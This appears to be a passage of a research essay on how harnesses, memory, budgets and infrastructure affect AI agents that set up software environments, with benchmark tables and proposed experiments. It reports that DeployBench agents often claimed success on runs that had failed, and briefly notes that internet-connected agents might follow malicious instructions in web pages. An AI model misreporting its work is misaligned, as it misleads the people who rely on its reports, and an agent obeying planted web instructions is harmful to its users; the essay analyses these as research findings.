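Bricken's emphasis on reliability has also held up well. Most of GPT-5.4's failures in HerAgent were on tasks it solved in another attempt. Research code is the main exception. An agent setting up a research project may have to run part of an experiment before it learns whether an early choice was right, and that run can take up much of its available time.

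## What a harness adds with the model held fixed

If agents struggle to build their own feedback loop, people can build one for them. HerAgent is an attempt to do this for environment setup. Li and colleagues compared it with earlier agents that used the same models, and also tested altered versions of it, all with GPT-5.4. Since each comparison holds the model fixed, any difference in success must come from the harness, from how much the agent spent, or from chance.

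### How HerAgent works

HerAgent first has the model explore the project with read-only commands. The model notes the project's languages, build files and test locations.

The model then writes the whole setup as a series of *blocks*. A block is a group of commands that do one job, such as installing system packages, along with a short check that the job worked. A block that prepares pytest, for example, might end by running pytest to list the tests it can find. Li and colleagues suggest seven kinds of block, and the model can merge, split or skip them to suit the project.

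The harness runs the blocks in order. When a block's commands and check both succeed, it saves a copy of the container, called a *checkpoint*. If either fails, the model tries a fix in the running container. If the fix works, the harness adds it to the block's script and reruns the block from the previous checkpoint. It accepts the fix only if this rerun also succeeds.

If repairs to a block keep failing, the model looks for an earlier block that may have caused the fault. The harness then restores the checkpoint from before that block, and the model repairs the setup from there. Once every block has passed, HerAgent reruns the whole series in a clean container. This catches setups that worked only because of something the model did but never wrote into the script.

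Li and colleagues divide the DataHub setup into four blocks. The second installs Node 17, and the frontend fails in the fourth. The blocks make the mistake easier to undo, though they don't necessarily help the agent find it sooner, since a check on the second block might well have passed with Node installed and running. HerAgent can return to the checkpoint after command 3, choose another version of Node and repeat the rest. In the researchers' example, an agent that undoes only the last command spends about a dozen more commands cleaning up. An agent that rewrites the whole script repeats the work that had succeeded and may introduce new mistakes into it.

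### Results against earlier agents

| Benchmark | Shared model | Earlier agent | HerAgent, same model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench (50 projects) | GPT-4o-mini | ExecutionAgent, 66.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Repo2Run-Bench (420 projects) | GPT-4o | Repo2Run, 86.0% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| SetupBench (54 repository tasks) | GPT-4.1 | OpenHands, 46.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| Installamatic-Bench (40 projects) | GPT-4o-mini | Installamatic, 52.0% | 85.0% | 92.5% |

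HerAgent's large gains are over OpenHands, which is a general-purpose agent, and Installamatic, which writes a complete container recipe from a project's documentation and has little chance to repair it. ExecutionAgent and Repo2Run were already built to work through a setup one command at a time. Against them, HerAgent solved only two more projects out of 50 and about five more out of 420. But it was much cheaper, at $0.42 per project on Repo2Run-Bench compared with $3.56 for Repo2Run.

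The scoring rules also differ between agents. HerAgent, ExecutionAgent and Repo2Run get credit for a task if any of three attempts succeeds, while Installamatic gets ten attempts. Li and colleagues state no such rule for OpenHands. If OpenHands had only one attempt per task, it would be fairer to compare its 46.3% with HerAgent's single-attempt average of about 59%, which would cut the gain from 24 points to about 12. The comparison with Installamatic is biased against HerAgent, which did better with fewer attempts. Li and colleagues used published results for the earlier agents instead of rerunning them, so changes in packages or project versions could account for some of the differences.

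### Why similar spending gave different results

The experiment with altered versions of HerAgent avoids most of these problems, because every version used GPT-5.4 on the same 54 tasks. In the table, "passed its own checks" means the finished setup ran in a clean container and passed the checks the model had written. "Solved" means it also passed the benchmark's check.

| Version | Passed its own checks | Solved | Cost per task |
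|---|---|---|---|
| Full HerAgent | 96.3% | 90.7% | $0.308 |
| Single commands, with repairs saved | 87.0% | 77.8% | $0.168 |
| Blocks, but the model rewrites a failed block instead of repairing it | 90.7% | 74.1% | $0.120 |
| Single commands, with failed commands undone | 68.5% | 53.7% | $0.176 |
| Arbitrary blocks | 68.5% | 48.1% | $0.326 |
| Whole script, rewritten after each failure | 53.7% | 46.3% | $0.372 |
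| Blocks, but without saving repairs | 37.0% | 25.9% | $0.074 |

In the version with arbitrary blocks, the harness cut the setup script mechanically into eight pieces. A cut might fall halfway through installing a language, where there is nothing sensible to test, and the checkpoint would then save a half-finished installation. This made the checks much less reliable. Of the 37 setups that passed their own checks, only 26 also passed the benchmark's checks, compared with 49 of 52 for the full system.

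Poor checks are expensive because repairs can account for most of the cost of a setup. Li and colleagues found that running the next block cost less than a cent on average, while a repair cost between 6 and 20 cents. An agent that repairs the wrong block therefore spends about as much as one that repairs the right block, but makes little progress.

Rewriting the whole script wastes money in a different way, because the model also rewrites the parts that already worked. This version took the second-fewest steps, behind the one without saved repairs, but each step was expensive.

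The version that didn't save its repairs cost the least and did worst. When the model fixed a fault in the running container, the fix wasn't saved to the script, so the fault came back when the harness ran the script in a clean container. The agent completed all its blocks on 36 tasks, but only 20 of those setups completed the clean run, and 14 passed the benchmark's check. Some of the 16 setups that failed the clean run may have been usable in their original containers, which might be enough for someone who needs one working machine but not for someone who needs to rebuild the environment every week. Even 36 is well below the full system's 52, so failures in the clean run don't account for the whole difference.

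The version that ran single commands and saved its repairs solved 77.8% of the tasks, at about half the cost of the full system and in a quarter of the time. The full system solved seven more tasks, though some of that lead could be due to chance. When the agent undid failed commands instead of saving repairs, its success rate fell to 53.7%, so how it recovered from errors mattered more than whether it worked in blocks. The blocks are still worth the money if an engineer has to finish the failed tasks at $60 each, because they add 14 cents per task and would save an average of about $7.70 per task in the engineer's time.

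None of these versions is a plain agent. Li and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.4 in OpenHands or a similar harness, so their results don't show how many of the 49 solved tasks needed HerAgent.

### Reusing experience from earlier setups

HerAgent starts each project with no record of earlier ones. Two other harnesses try to give agents the advantage of an engineer who has set up fifty projects and will recognise many of the problems in the next one.

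The agent in *SetupX* can search a store of fixes that worked on other projects. Each entry contains the error messages that indicate a problem, written advice, commands that apply the fix, and a record of how often it has helped. One entry, on version conflicts in the Python package manager Poetry, includes a warning not to get around them by installing packages by hand. Before trying a stored fix, the agent saves a copy of the container so that it can return to that copy, or to any earlier one, if the fix turns out badly.

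The researchers ran every system with the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, on 100 Python projects from EnvBench. SetupX succeeded on 92% of the projects with its store of fixes and on 82% without it. Claude Code succeeded on 73% and ExecutionAgent on 59%. When the researchers added misleading entries to the store and removed the step in which a model picks out the relevant ones, SetupX's success rate fell to 81%, no better than with no store.

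These scores come from the researchers' own procedure, in which one agent looks for faults in the finished environment and another decides whether they are real. SetupX's agent must pass a similar inspection before it can finish, which probably gives it an advantage over Claude Code.

Replacing Qwen3.5-plus with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 left SetupX's success rate at 92% and made it about ten times as expensive. The researchers conclude that the harness's design matters more than the model's strength at this level. But they tested Claude only in the version with stored fixes. Claude might have scored well above 82% without them. If so, the fixes would be making up for knowledge that a stronger model already has.

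*EnvPilot* adds a similar memory to SWE-Agent, a general coding agent that the researchers had adapted for setup. The memory contains 667 entries, each with a problem, an explanation and a command. The entries come from projects that don't appear in the benchmark, so the agent can't look up the answer. Before the agent starts work, a model reads the project's files, predicts what might go wrong and retrieves the ten most relevant entries.

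With DeepSeek-V3, the memory raised average success over three trials from 62.2% to 74.1%. Token use rose only from about 199,000 to 218,000 per task, so the memory did more than let the agent work for longer. In one example, the agent without the memory tried to set up Nuxt, a JavaScript framework, but installed a very old version of Node and got stuck repeating general-purpose fixes. With the memory, it learned that Nuxt needed Node 20 and that it should build the project before running the tests.

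Experience from other projects can also mislead the agent. On the 25 projects in C and C++, it succeeded on 68% without the memory and 60% with it. The difference is only two projects, but the researchers suggest that tools in these languages vary so much that a fix for one project is easy to misapply to another. Retrieving twenty entries instead of ten lowered the overall success rate from 75.0% to 71.4%.

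### Harness effects across models and tasks

The best harness for one model may be a poor choice for another. EnvPilot also tested RepoLaunch, which guides the model through a specialised setup workflow and includes a tool that helps it avoid package versions newer than the project. With GPT-4o-mini, RepoLaunch succeeded on 40.2% of the tasks and the more general SWE-Agent on 24.1%. With the stronger DeepSeek-V3, RepoLaunch succeeded on 55.4% and SWE-Agent on 62.5%.

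In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found similar reversals outside environment setup. They used a public leaderboard on which 18 models had attempted tasks such as coding, web browsing and scientific work, often in two harnesses each. In the most extreme cases, a harness designed for the task matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that model progress takes roughly two years to cut prices that much. After adjusting for price and benchmark difficulty, they found that the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

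Changing the harness also changed how models ranked. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, any two models had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order. By contrast, one harness for scientific data analysis made every model tested more accurate and cheaper to run.

Gundlach and colleagues caution that they measured most gains against a single general harness, and that a worse one would have made every alternative look better. They also note that most of the specialised harnesses appeared on only one benchmark and may work badly elsewhere. The size of the effect therefore doesn't reliably show how much a harness would add to environment setup.

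However, a hundredfold difference in cost between harnesses makes it harder to tell whether agents are short of compute, because a model with the same token budget could look badly short in one harness and have plenty to spare in another.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models in three harnesses and found that Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 percentage points between harnesses. That gap excludes runs that failed because of a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if they count as wrong answers. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. Starace had registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their harness, and the Opus 4.7 result went against it. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised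 the work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that harnesses will stop mattering as models improve.

### Three explanations for the gain

A harness might help by directing compute to where it helps most. HerAgent's results fit this explanation well. HerAgent matched Repo2Run's success rate for about an eighth of the cost, and altered versions of it wasted money on repairs in the wrong place or on rewriting scripts that were mostly right. If this were the only way a harness helped, a plain agent should be able to catch up by spending more. Shi and colleagues' agent gained little from a larger budget, but nobody seems to have tried this with a model as strong as GPT-5.4.

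Alternatively, the harness might replace a planning ability that the model lacks. The poor result with arbitrary blocks doesn't show this, because in the full system GPT-5.4 itself divides the setup into blocks, with only general guidance from people. The altered version replaced the model's divisions with mechanical ones. The drop from 90.7% to 48.1% therefore shows that good divisions are valuable and that GPT-5.4 could make them with that guidance. Testing whether it needs the guidance would require removing the seven suggested kinds of block and leaving the rest of HerAgent unchanged.

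The missing-ability explanation is more convincing for weaker models. GPT-4o-mini did much better with RepoLaunch's fixed workflow than in a general harness, while DeepSeek-V3 did worse with the workflow. We would expect this if the workflow supplies something the smaller model lacks and the larger one already has. EnvPilot's memory nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's success rate, from 24.1% to 46.4%, but largely by supplying facts and commands rather than a plan.

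The harness might also enforce a requirement that nobody gave the agent. HerAgent's rule about saving repairs is the clearest case. An agent asked for a working environment has no obvious reason to make sure its script also works on a clean machine. If its instructions said that someone would rerun the script from the beginning, a capable model might well save its own repairs.

*SetupX* gives a similar example, a test with 22 groups of projects that have to work together. The SetupX agent and another coding agent, Qwen Code, each got one of the top two grades on 17 groups, but SetupX got the top grade on six and Qwen Code on only one. Qwen Code often left pytest uninstalled, or found the tests and stopped without running them. Installing pytest and running the tests are easy for an agent that knows it is expected to do them.

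The harness seems most likely to help GPT-5.4 through a mixture of directing its compute well and supplying unstated requirements. The model can plan a setup and trace a fault back to an earlier stage, at least when the harness prompts it to. People mostly supply working habits, such as testing after each stage, saving what worked, and looking further back when a repair keeps failing. Failing to follow these habits unprompted is a real weakness, but a few sentences of instruction might correct much of it.

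### Can scaffolding hide a lack of ability?

Some critics argue that heavy scaffolding makes a model look more capable than it is, because a large part of intelligence is working out the steps for oneself. If people break a job into small steps and write instructions for each one, they may have done the hardest part themselves. The agent then does well until it meets something the instructions don't cover. One critic compares this to the Egyptian army in the 1973 war, which fought effectively while it followed a carefully rehearsed plan but lost much of its cohesion once events went beyond the plan.

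The usual reply, that people depend on tools too, leaves out how specific the help is. Nobody concludes that a programmer who works faster with a good text editor can't program, but an editor is useful for almost any project. A script that installs the right version of Node for DataHub is useful only for DataHub.

By this standard, HerAgent falls in between. It works on unfamiliar projects in several languages, but it is useful only for setup, and the critics could fairly say that people worked out in advance how setups tend to fail. The scaffolding would be less of a concern if the agent could have written it itself.

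### Agents that write their own scaffolding

Agents already write some of their own scaffolding. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for projects too long to fit in one context window. An "initializer agent" sets up the environment in the first session, and a coding agent continues the work in later ones. According to MPT Solutions' *The Model Doesn't Matter. The Harness Does*, the first agent writes a setup script, a list of features to build and a file for recording progress. The same model fills both roles, so in effect it prepares the environment for itself.

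Anthropic's engineers still decided to have a setup script and to have later sessions use the files the first agent leaves. The job may also be easier than most setups in this field's benchmarks. In MPT Solutions' example, the agent builds a new application, so it can choose packages it knows will work together, whereas an agent setting up DataHub has to find out what other people chose.

Models also write much of the content of the other harnesses, including HerAgent's blocks and checks, though people designed the overall procedures. In EnvPilot, people wrote about three to five examples of a good memory entry, and a model then produced all 667 entries from records of earlier runs. SetupX also uses models to write its entries, and it ranks them higher or lower in later searches depending on whether they helped.

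It is unclear whether a model could also design the procedure, because nobody appears to have asked an agent to invent its own setup harness and compared the result with HerAgent. The technical part doesn't look especially difficult, since HerAgent saves and restores its checkpoints with two ordinary Docker commands. An agent confined to a single container may not have permission to run them, but that restricts its access rather than its ability.

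Human designs also go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a harness contains assumptions about what Claude can't do alone, and that better models can make those assumptions wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when its context window was nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness. They had to reconsider the resets when they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5. Zapvol's *Agent = Model + Harness* claims that Claude Opus 4.6 planned long projects well enough to make another part of a harness unnecessary, though a marketing page is weak evidence. Engineers also keep adding parts. Anthropic's later harness for building complete applications used three agents, one each to plan, do and evaluate the work.

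Gundlach and colleagues think harnesses will probably remain as important as they are now or become more so, though they consider the possibility that future models will build the tools they need as they go. Cost is one reason to agree with them. People can design a setup harness once, and agents can then use it on thousands of projects. Even an agent that could work out the same procedure itself would waste tokens doing so every time, so companies may keep using human-built harnesses long after their agents could manage without them.

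## Failures that neither explanation covers

If a project needs a package from a company's private server and nobody has given the agent the password, neither more tokens nor a better model will help. This isn't a capability gap, because a human engineer would be stuck too.

When Li and colleagues classified HerAgent's failures, they set aside 115 of the 1,019 records, or about 11%, because the cause was external. These causes were network faults, missing credentials, unsuitable hardware, failures of outside services and too little disk space. They don't report how many records had each cause, so most of the 115 could be network faults that would disappear on a second try, or missing credentials that would stop every attempt.

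The 11% is a share of records, not of attempts. The published success counts imply only 874 failed attempts, which is fewer than the number of records, so a record can't simply be one failed attempt. External failures would probably make up a larger share in ordinary use, such as when a company runs the same agent on its own code, because the benchmarks consist mostly of public projects, which rarely need private access.

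### Missing access, hardware and packages

Some companies withhold credentials from agents on purpose. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex runs a setup phase first, with network access and any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline by default. If the setup script left out a private package, the agent may well notice that it is missing but cannot install it under these settings.

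Data can be missing as well. *DeployBench* excluded candidate papers whose datasets or model weights were unavailable. This was reasonable, since no agent could have succeeded on them, but it means the scores don't show how often missing data would stop an agent given a randomly chosen paper.

Hardware limits depend partly on where people run the agent. Of the 51 tasks in *DeployBench*, 22 need a GPU and five need a custom Linux kernel. A container uses its host machine's kernel and can't run a different one, which is partly why *DeployBench* bans Docker. An agent confined to an ordinary container could fail all five kernel tasks even if it were as good at setup as an agent that passed them.

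Packages that are no longer available are harder to classify, because a good engineer can sometimes replace them. SILT, a data storage system from 2011, uses parts of the parallel programming library TBB that newer versions no longer include. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the simpler problems, gave up on this one and reported that the setup was only partly complete. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line substitute for the missing part and changed eight other files, and the result passed the benchmark's check. GPT-5.4-Mini therefore failed because it was less capable, even though the dependency was unavailable to both models.

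Some of the 904 failures that Li and colleagues kept may have been impossible to fix, because they define their largest category, missing dependencies, to include unavailable packages as well as ones the agent hadn't installed. Nobody appears to have counted how many setups fail because a package has disappeared.

Instructions that omit a dependency are usually less of an obstacle, at least if the agent can run the code. GPT-4o missed unlisted packages in Kovrigin and colleagues' study, but it had to write its scripts without running anything. An agent with a shell can often learn what is missing from the error message. For example, when HerAgent failed because of a missing audio library, the message was "PortAudio library not found", which should be enough for a capable agent to fix the problem.

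Other errors are less helpful. The tests for a project called kronfluence failed because a setting named LOCAL_RANK was missing. Tools that run one job as several processes normally supply this setting, which gives each process its number on the machine. The error message contains the setting's name but no explanation of it, so an agent has to know about such tools or look them up.

### Unclear goals and faulty checks

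An agent can also fail because its instructions don't define success. One task in *DeployBench* uses the code for AdaLoRA, an efficient method for adapting language models. GPT-5.3-Codex had to prepare the environment and run a smoke test, a quick check that software works at all. Its instructions suggested a small demo and ruled out the full experiments. The agent installed AdaLoRA's own library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The hidden check ran a cut-down version of the paper's experiment, with 64 training examples and three training steps, and failed because a Hugging Face package was missing.

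The researchers blame the agent's judgment, and they are partly right. The instructions also mentioned that the user would run experiments later, so a careful engineer would have installed what those experiments needed. But nobody told the agent which experiment mattered, and its test was the kind the instructions specified.

This problem may account for many of the benchmark's failures. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent ended the run itself. 32 of these runs were by GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and in every one the agent had run a meaningful check on the project before stopping. The check tested the wrong thing, missed a requirement of the task, or was weaker than the benchmark's hidden check. Some of these agents would probably have succeeded with the same budget and skills if they had known the target.

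Sometimes the environment works but the check is wrong. That may have happened in the HerAgent failure where pytest treated a template as finished code. If the agent chose that check, the agent made the mistake. But the fault may have been in Repo2Run-Bench, one of the four benchmarks, which judges an environment by whether pytest can run or collect the project's tests. Li and colleagues don't specify which.

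Faulty checks are hard to find automatically. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human judgments to predict whether tests verified a software repair properly. It was right on 67% of 413 examples, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored 56%. The tests were for repairs rather than setups, but EnvBench's check for missing imports can also reject a working environment. Training on faulty tests makes the problem worse, because the model learns to avoid right answers that fail them.

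### How much the machine affects the score

An agent can also have plenty of tokens but too little memory or processing power on the machine where its commands run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much this affects results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks that McFadyen and colleagues also used.

The study began when Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed the container if it used more, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that was going well. Infrastructure errors were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the tasks.

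Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from the strict limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without limits. The success rate barely changed up to three times the recommended resources, because most runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. It rose by almost 4 points between that level and no limits, for a total gain of 6 points over the strict limits.

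The later gain was larger than the fall in errors, so it didn't come only from preventing crashes. With more memory, agents could install large packages and run demanding test suites. In the task bn-fit-modify, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they have written any solution code. Other AI models avoid this by writing the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library.

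An agent setting up someone else's project usually can't avoid installing its packages, because that is the job. Setup might therefore be more sensitive to memory than many coding tasks are, though Anthropic didn't test it separately. On SWE-bench, where the environments are already prepared, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each.

Six points is small compared with the differences in the setup literature, and can't explain why HerAgent solved almost twice as many SetupBench tasks as the version with arbitrary blocks. But it matters for small differences, and so does chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. Shi and colleagues' agent scored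 2.9 points higher with a larger budget, which is within that range. They used a different benchmark, but such a small gain is weak evidence that the budget helped at all.

Even large companies have trouble running these environments. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure challenges. The results don't show how either model would have done on the other 23.

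### Why people prepare environments that agents could set up

People often prepare an environment for reasons that would remain even if agents were excellent at setup, and the clearest is network security. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that an agent with internet access might follow malicious instructions in a web page, leak code or secrets, download malware, or use material that its licence doesn't permit. Codex therefore keeps the agent offline by default in the cloud. Someone or something else then has to download the packages first, even if the agent knows which ones it needs.

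Repeatability is another reason to use human-built setup. An agent that sets up the same project twice may choose different packages, so a test that passed on Monday might fail on Tuesday for reasons unrelated to the code. A fixed script makes this less likely. It also saves the time agents would spend repeating the setup, even if all of them would succeed. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex stores prepared environments and, for business customers, shares them among everyone with access.

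Researchers who compare models start each one from the same environment for a similar reason. Otherwise a failed repair might be due to a package the model had installed an hour earlier.

Training needs even more control. Badertdinov and colleagues prepared 21,336 repair tasks, mainly for others to train agents on. For each task, they ran the tests before and after the known fix, requiring at least one test to fail before it and every test to pass after it. They also recorded the exact version of every package. Without a stable environment, a package change could make a correct repair fail its tests, and training would penalize the model for it.

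The same researchers also tried letting an interactive agent do the installation. It occasionally did better than their fixed procedure, but they kept the procedure because the agent used far more resources. The procedure produced a working recipe for at least one task in only 31% of the projects, but they had thousands to choose from and could do without the rest. Their choice shows that setup by agents took a lot of resources in 2025, but it doesn't show that agents couldn't do the job.

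People can keep supplying environments after agents have stopped needing the help. For example, GitHub describes its setup file for Copilot as optional and provides a prompt for having Copilot write it. A person then reviews the steps and runs them once as a test. Someone surveying projects would count this file as scaffolding that people supply, even though Copilot wrote it.

If a step in the setup file fails, GitHub skips the remaining steps and lets Copilot start on the half-prepared machine, which would make little sense if Copilot could never finish a setup by itself. OpenAI is stricter with its hosted agents and doesn't start the agent if a setup command fails.

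This evidence doesn't prove that agents can set up environments alone. GitHub also says Copilot is slow and unreliable at installing software itself, so its customers may prepare environments partly because they have to. Finding out how much of this help is necessary requires testing agents without the prepared environment.

### Would a skilled engineer have asked?

Many of these failures are arguably still capability failures, because the agent didn't recognise what it lacked. A skilled engineer who lacks a password notices this and asks for it, rather than repeatedly trying to install the package or reporting that everything works. Similarly, when the goal was unclear in the AdaLoRA case, an engineer could have asked which experiment the user planned to run.

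The reply seems right for unclear goals and for dependencies that the instructions omit. It is only partly right for passwords and hardware, because a capable agent can notice what is missing but may need someone else to provide it. An agent that stops and reports exactly which credential it needs has done everything an engineer could do, so a benchmark that scores this as an ordinary failure mismeasures the agent's ability. The reply is wrong for a faulty hidden check, because the agent never sees the check.

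Agents' own reports in *DeployBench* are some evidence of how well they notice problems. Of the 102 failed runs that agents ended themselves, 60 came with a report of success and 32 with a report of partial success. Only one run reported as a partial success passed the hidden check, so those reports were reliable. GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro reported success in all 32 of their self-ended failures, while the two weaker models did so in 28 of 70. The stronger models may keep working on the problems they notice, so that the runs they end themselves are mostly ones where they noticed nothing wrong. That would explain the difference without their being less honest or less careful.

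But these agents had nobody to ask. They were told to record what had failed and finish if they got stuck, so the benchmark can't show whether they would have asked a useful question. Some commercial agents, such as Codex, can stop and consult a person. Codex's approval policy specifies when it must ask before using the network or leaving its restricted environment. But asking for permission is easier than recognizing that information is missing, because the harness can detect a forbidden command automatically. Nobody appears to have tested setup agents on tasks where something is missing and a person is available to answer.

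## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Much of the research on setup changes several things at once. Cheng and colleagues' harness, for example, changed both how the agents worked and how much they spent. A clearer experiment would change only one thing, which could be the budget, the number of attempts, the model, the harness, or one piece of information, such as the right version of Node or the true cause of an error.

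The table shows the expected result of each test if agents fail because they lack inference-time compute, because the model lacks a capability, or because of an obstacle outside the agent, such as a missing password.

| Test | Too little compute | Capability gap | Obstacle outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget | Success keeps rising, and many failed runs had hit a limit | Success levels off while feasible tasks remain unsolved | Success levels off at the same tasks for every model |
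| Repeat the attempt | Most tasks succeed at least once | The same tasks fail every time | The same tasks fail every time |
| Change the model at equal spend | The weaker model catches up when its budget grows | The stronger model solves tasks that the weaker one never does | No change |
| Change the harness at equal spend | A less wasteful harness does better, and a plain one catches up with more budget | The same tasks fail in every reasonable harness | No change, unless the harness supplies what was missing |
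| Supply one missing piece | The agent finishes sooner, but a larger budget would have worked too | Tasks that failed at every budget now succeed | Only the missing access, hardware or goal helps |

A plain agent might fail at every budget while the same model succeeds in HerAgent for a few cents. The model would then need scaffolding without having a capability gap, a result that fits none of the columns.

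Nobody appears to have run all five tests on environment setup. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, though they studied other kinds of task. They used 1,872 tasks from nine benchmarks, including factual questions, spreadsheets and programming. They crossed four models with four harnesses and four options for written instructions, including none, and varied the budget in two of the harnesses. They ran each combination three times, for nearly 900,000 runs in total, so they could compare any two settings on the same tasks.

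### Repeated attempts at 54 setups

We can already run the repeated-attempt test for setup, because Li and colleagues published how often HerAgent solved each task in three attempts. The table compares their counts for SetupBench's 54 repository tasks with the counts we would expect if every task were equally hard.

| Successes in three attempts | GPT-4.1, actual | GPT-4.1, expected | GPT-5.4, actual | GPT-5.4, expected |
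|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 3.8 | 5 | 1.1 |
| One | 3 | 16.2 | 5 | 8.7 |
| Two | 13 | 23.0 | 19 | 23.3 |
| Three | 22 | 10.9 | 25 | 20.9 |

GPT-4.1 succeeded in 95 of its 162 attempts, or 58.6%. If that were its chance on every task, it would fail all three attempts at a task with probability (1 − 0.586)³, or about 7%. That is about 4 of the 54 tasks, but it failed every attempt on 16. Luck alone would produce a count that high less than once in a million times. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 72.8% of its attempts, so by the same calculation it should have failed every attempt on about one task. It did so on five, and luck alone would produce a count that high about once in 200 times.

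The 54 projects probably differ in difficulty. Suppose the model never solves some of them and solves each of the others with the same fixed probability on each attempt. For GPT-4.1, the best fit has about 38 solvable tasks, each with an 83% chance of success. This predicts that the model would solve 2.8 tasks once, 13.5 twice and 21.8 three times, and the actual counts were 3, 13 and 22. For GPT-5.4, the best fit has about 49 solvable tasks with an 80% chance each, and it matches the counts just as closely.

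Two adjustable numbers can fit four counts fairly easily, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. The counts are still weak evidence that GPT-4.1's chance of solving the hardest tasks was below 10% per attempt, the level used earlier to define a capability gap. At 10%, for every three of these tasks it failed on all three attempts, it would have solved about one other exactly once. The 16 tasks it always failed would then come with about five solved once, plus the two or three expected from the easier group. Only three tasks were solved once in total.

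When failures concentrate on the same tasks like this, more retries would help little. The model may lack something those tasks need, or the tasks may be impossible on that machine. Most of the 16 tasks that GPT-4.1 never solved were possible, because GPT-5.4 failed completely on only five tasks in the same harness and so must have solved at least 11 of the 16. The other five could be impossible, or too hard for both models.

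A shortage of compute could also make the same tasks fail every time, if they always needed more repairs than the harness allowed. That seems unlikely, since failed projects on SetupBench used an average of only 1.9 of the 20 repairs allowed.

Retrying helped GPT-5.4 more than the older GPT-4.1 on the same 54 projects. Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 72.8% to 90.7% and GPT-4.1's from 58.6% to 70.4%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, three attempts would have raised the rates to 98% for GPT-5.4 and 93% for GPT-4.1. Tasks that the model never solved accounted for 48 of GPT-4.1's 67 failed attempts, compared with 15 of GPT-5.4's 44. The capability explanation therefore fits GPT-4.1 better than GPT-5.4.

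But the three attempts may not have been equivalent. GPT-4.1 solved 48.1% of the tasks in the first round, 63.0% in the second and 64.8% in the third. GPT-5.4 also did worst in the first round (68.5%, then 75.9% and 74.1%). On the 420 projects in Repo2Run-Bench, GPT-4o went from 56.9% in the first round to 76.7% in the second, far too large a jump to be chance. Li and colleagues describe the attempts as independent and don't explain the difference. A network problem during the first round or a change to the harness afterwards could have caused it.

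If something went wrong in the first round, part of the gain from retrying is recovery from that problem. Measured from the average of the second and third rounds, the gain shrinks from about 12 points to 6.5 for GPT-4.1, and from 18 to 16 for GPT-5.4. Failures are still concentrated in particular tasks, though. If every task had the same chance of success within each round, we would expect only about four tasks with no successes for GPT-4.1 and one for GPT-5.4.

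### Flat budget curves

McFadyen and colleagues warn that if success stops rising as the budget grows, the apparent plateau may come from a limit on turns or time rather than the model's ability. Setup is especially prone to this because it involves long waits, and even HerAgent stops any command after 30 minutes. Researchers can check for this by recording why each run ended. If most of the failed runs at the plateau hit a time limit, the curve is weak evidence about what the model can do.

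Jin and colleagues avoided part of the problem by raising the caps on tokens, turns and time together. Scores rose by as much as 81 points on a set of tasks about following a company's operating procedures, and by 0.1 points on short factual questions. The contrast makes sense because working longer can't help a model recall a fact it never learned. A budget curve from one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to another, and the AISI curves for software repair may be of little use for predicting setup performance. But because the three caps rose together, the experiment doesn't show which one had been limiting the agents.

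A flat curve for a single project is even harder to interpret. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, followed five models on 134 tasks for at least 12 hours each. On individual tasks, agents sometimes made no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. The curves averaged over all tasks were smooth enough that the first 6.5 hours closely predicted the rest of the 12-hour run. A setup study would therefore need many projects to produce an informative average curve. Even then, an hour without progress on one project wouldn't show that the agent could never set it up.

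The EdgeBench agents also did better when they kept working with what they had learned than when they started over. In Shi and colleagues' setup experiment, however, trying several different routes at once worked best. A study that tested only long runs or only restarts could miss the better way to spend the same money.

### Changing the model or the harness

Swapping in a stronger model is the easiest test to run but one of the hardest to interpret. Jin and colleagues labelled failed runs by cause before looking at how any change affected them. When the cause was faulty reasoning, a missing fact or a refusal to answer, a stronger model raised success by 64.5 points more than the average of the other changes. When the cause was an error in carrying out the task, a richer harness raised success by 9.6 points more than the average alternative. These results are roughly what the capability and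 scaffolding explanations would predict. But the stronger model fixed the most runs in every category, including execution errors that a better harness could also fix, so its success doesn't prove that the weaker model lacked an ability.

Equal resources make the comparison fairer, but researchers have to choose how to measure them. Runs with the same token count can use different amounts of computation. Dollar costs reflect what a buyer pays, but prices include profit margins and change over time. A good study would compare success at equal dollar cost and also publish the token counts.

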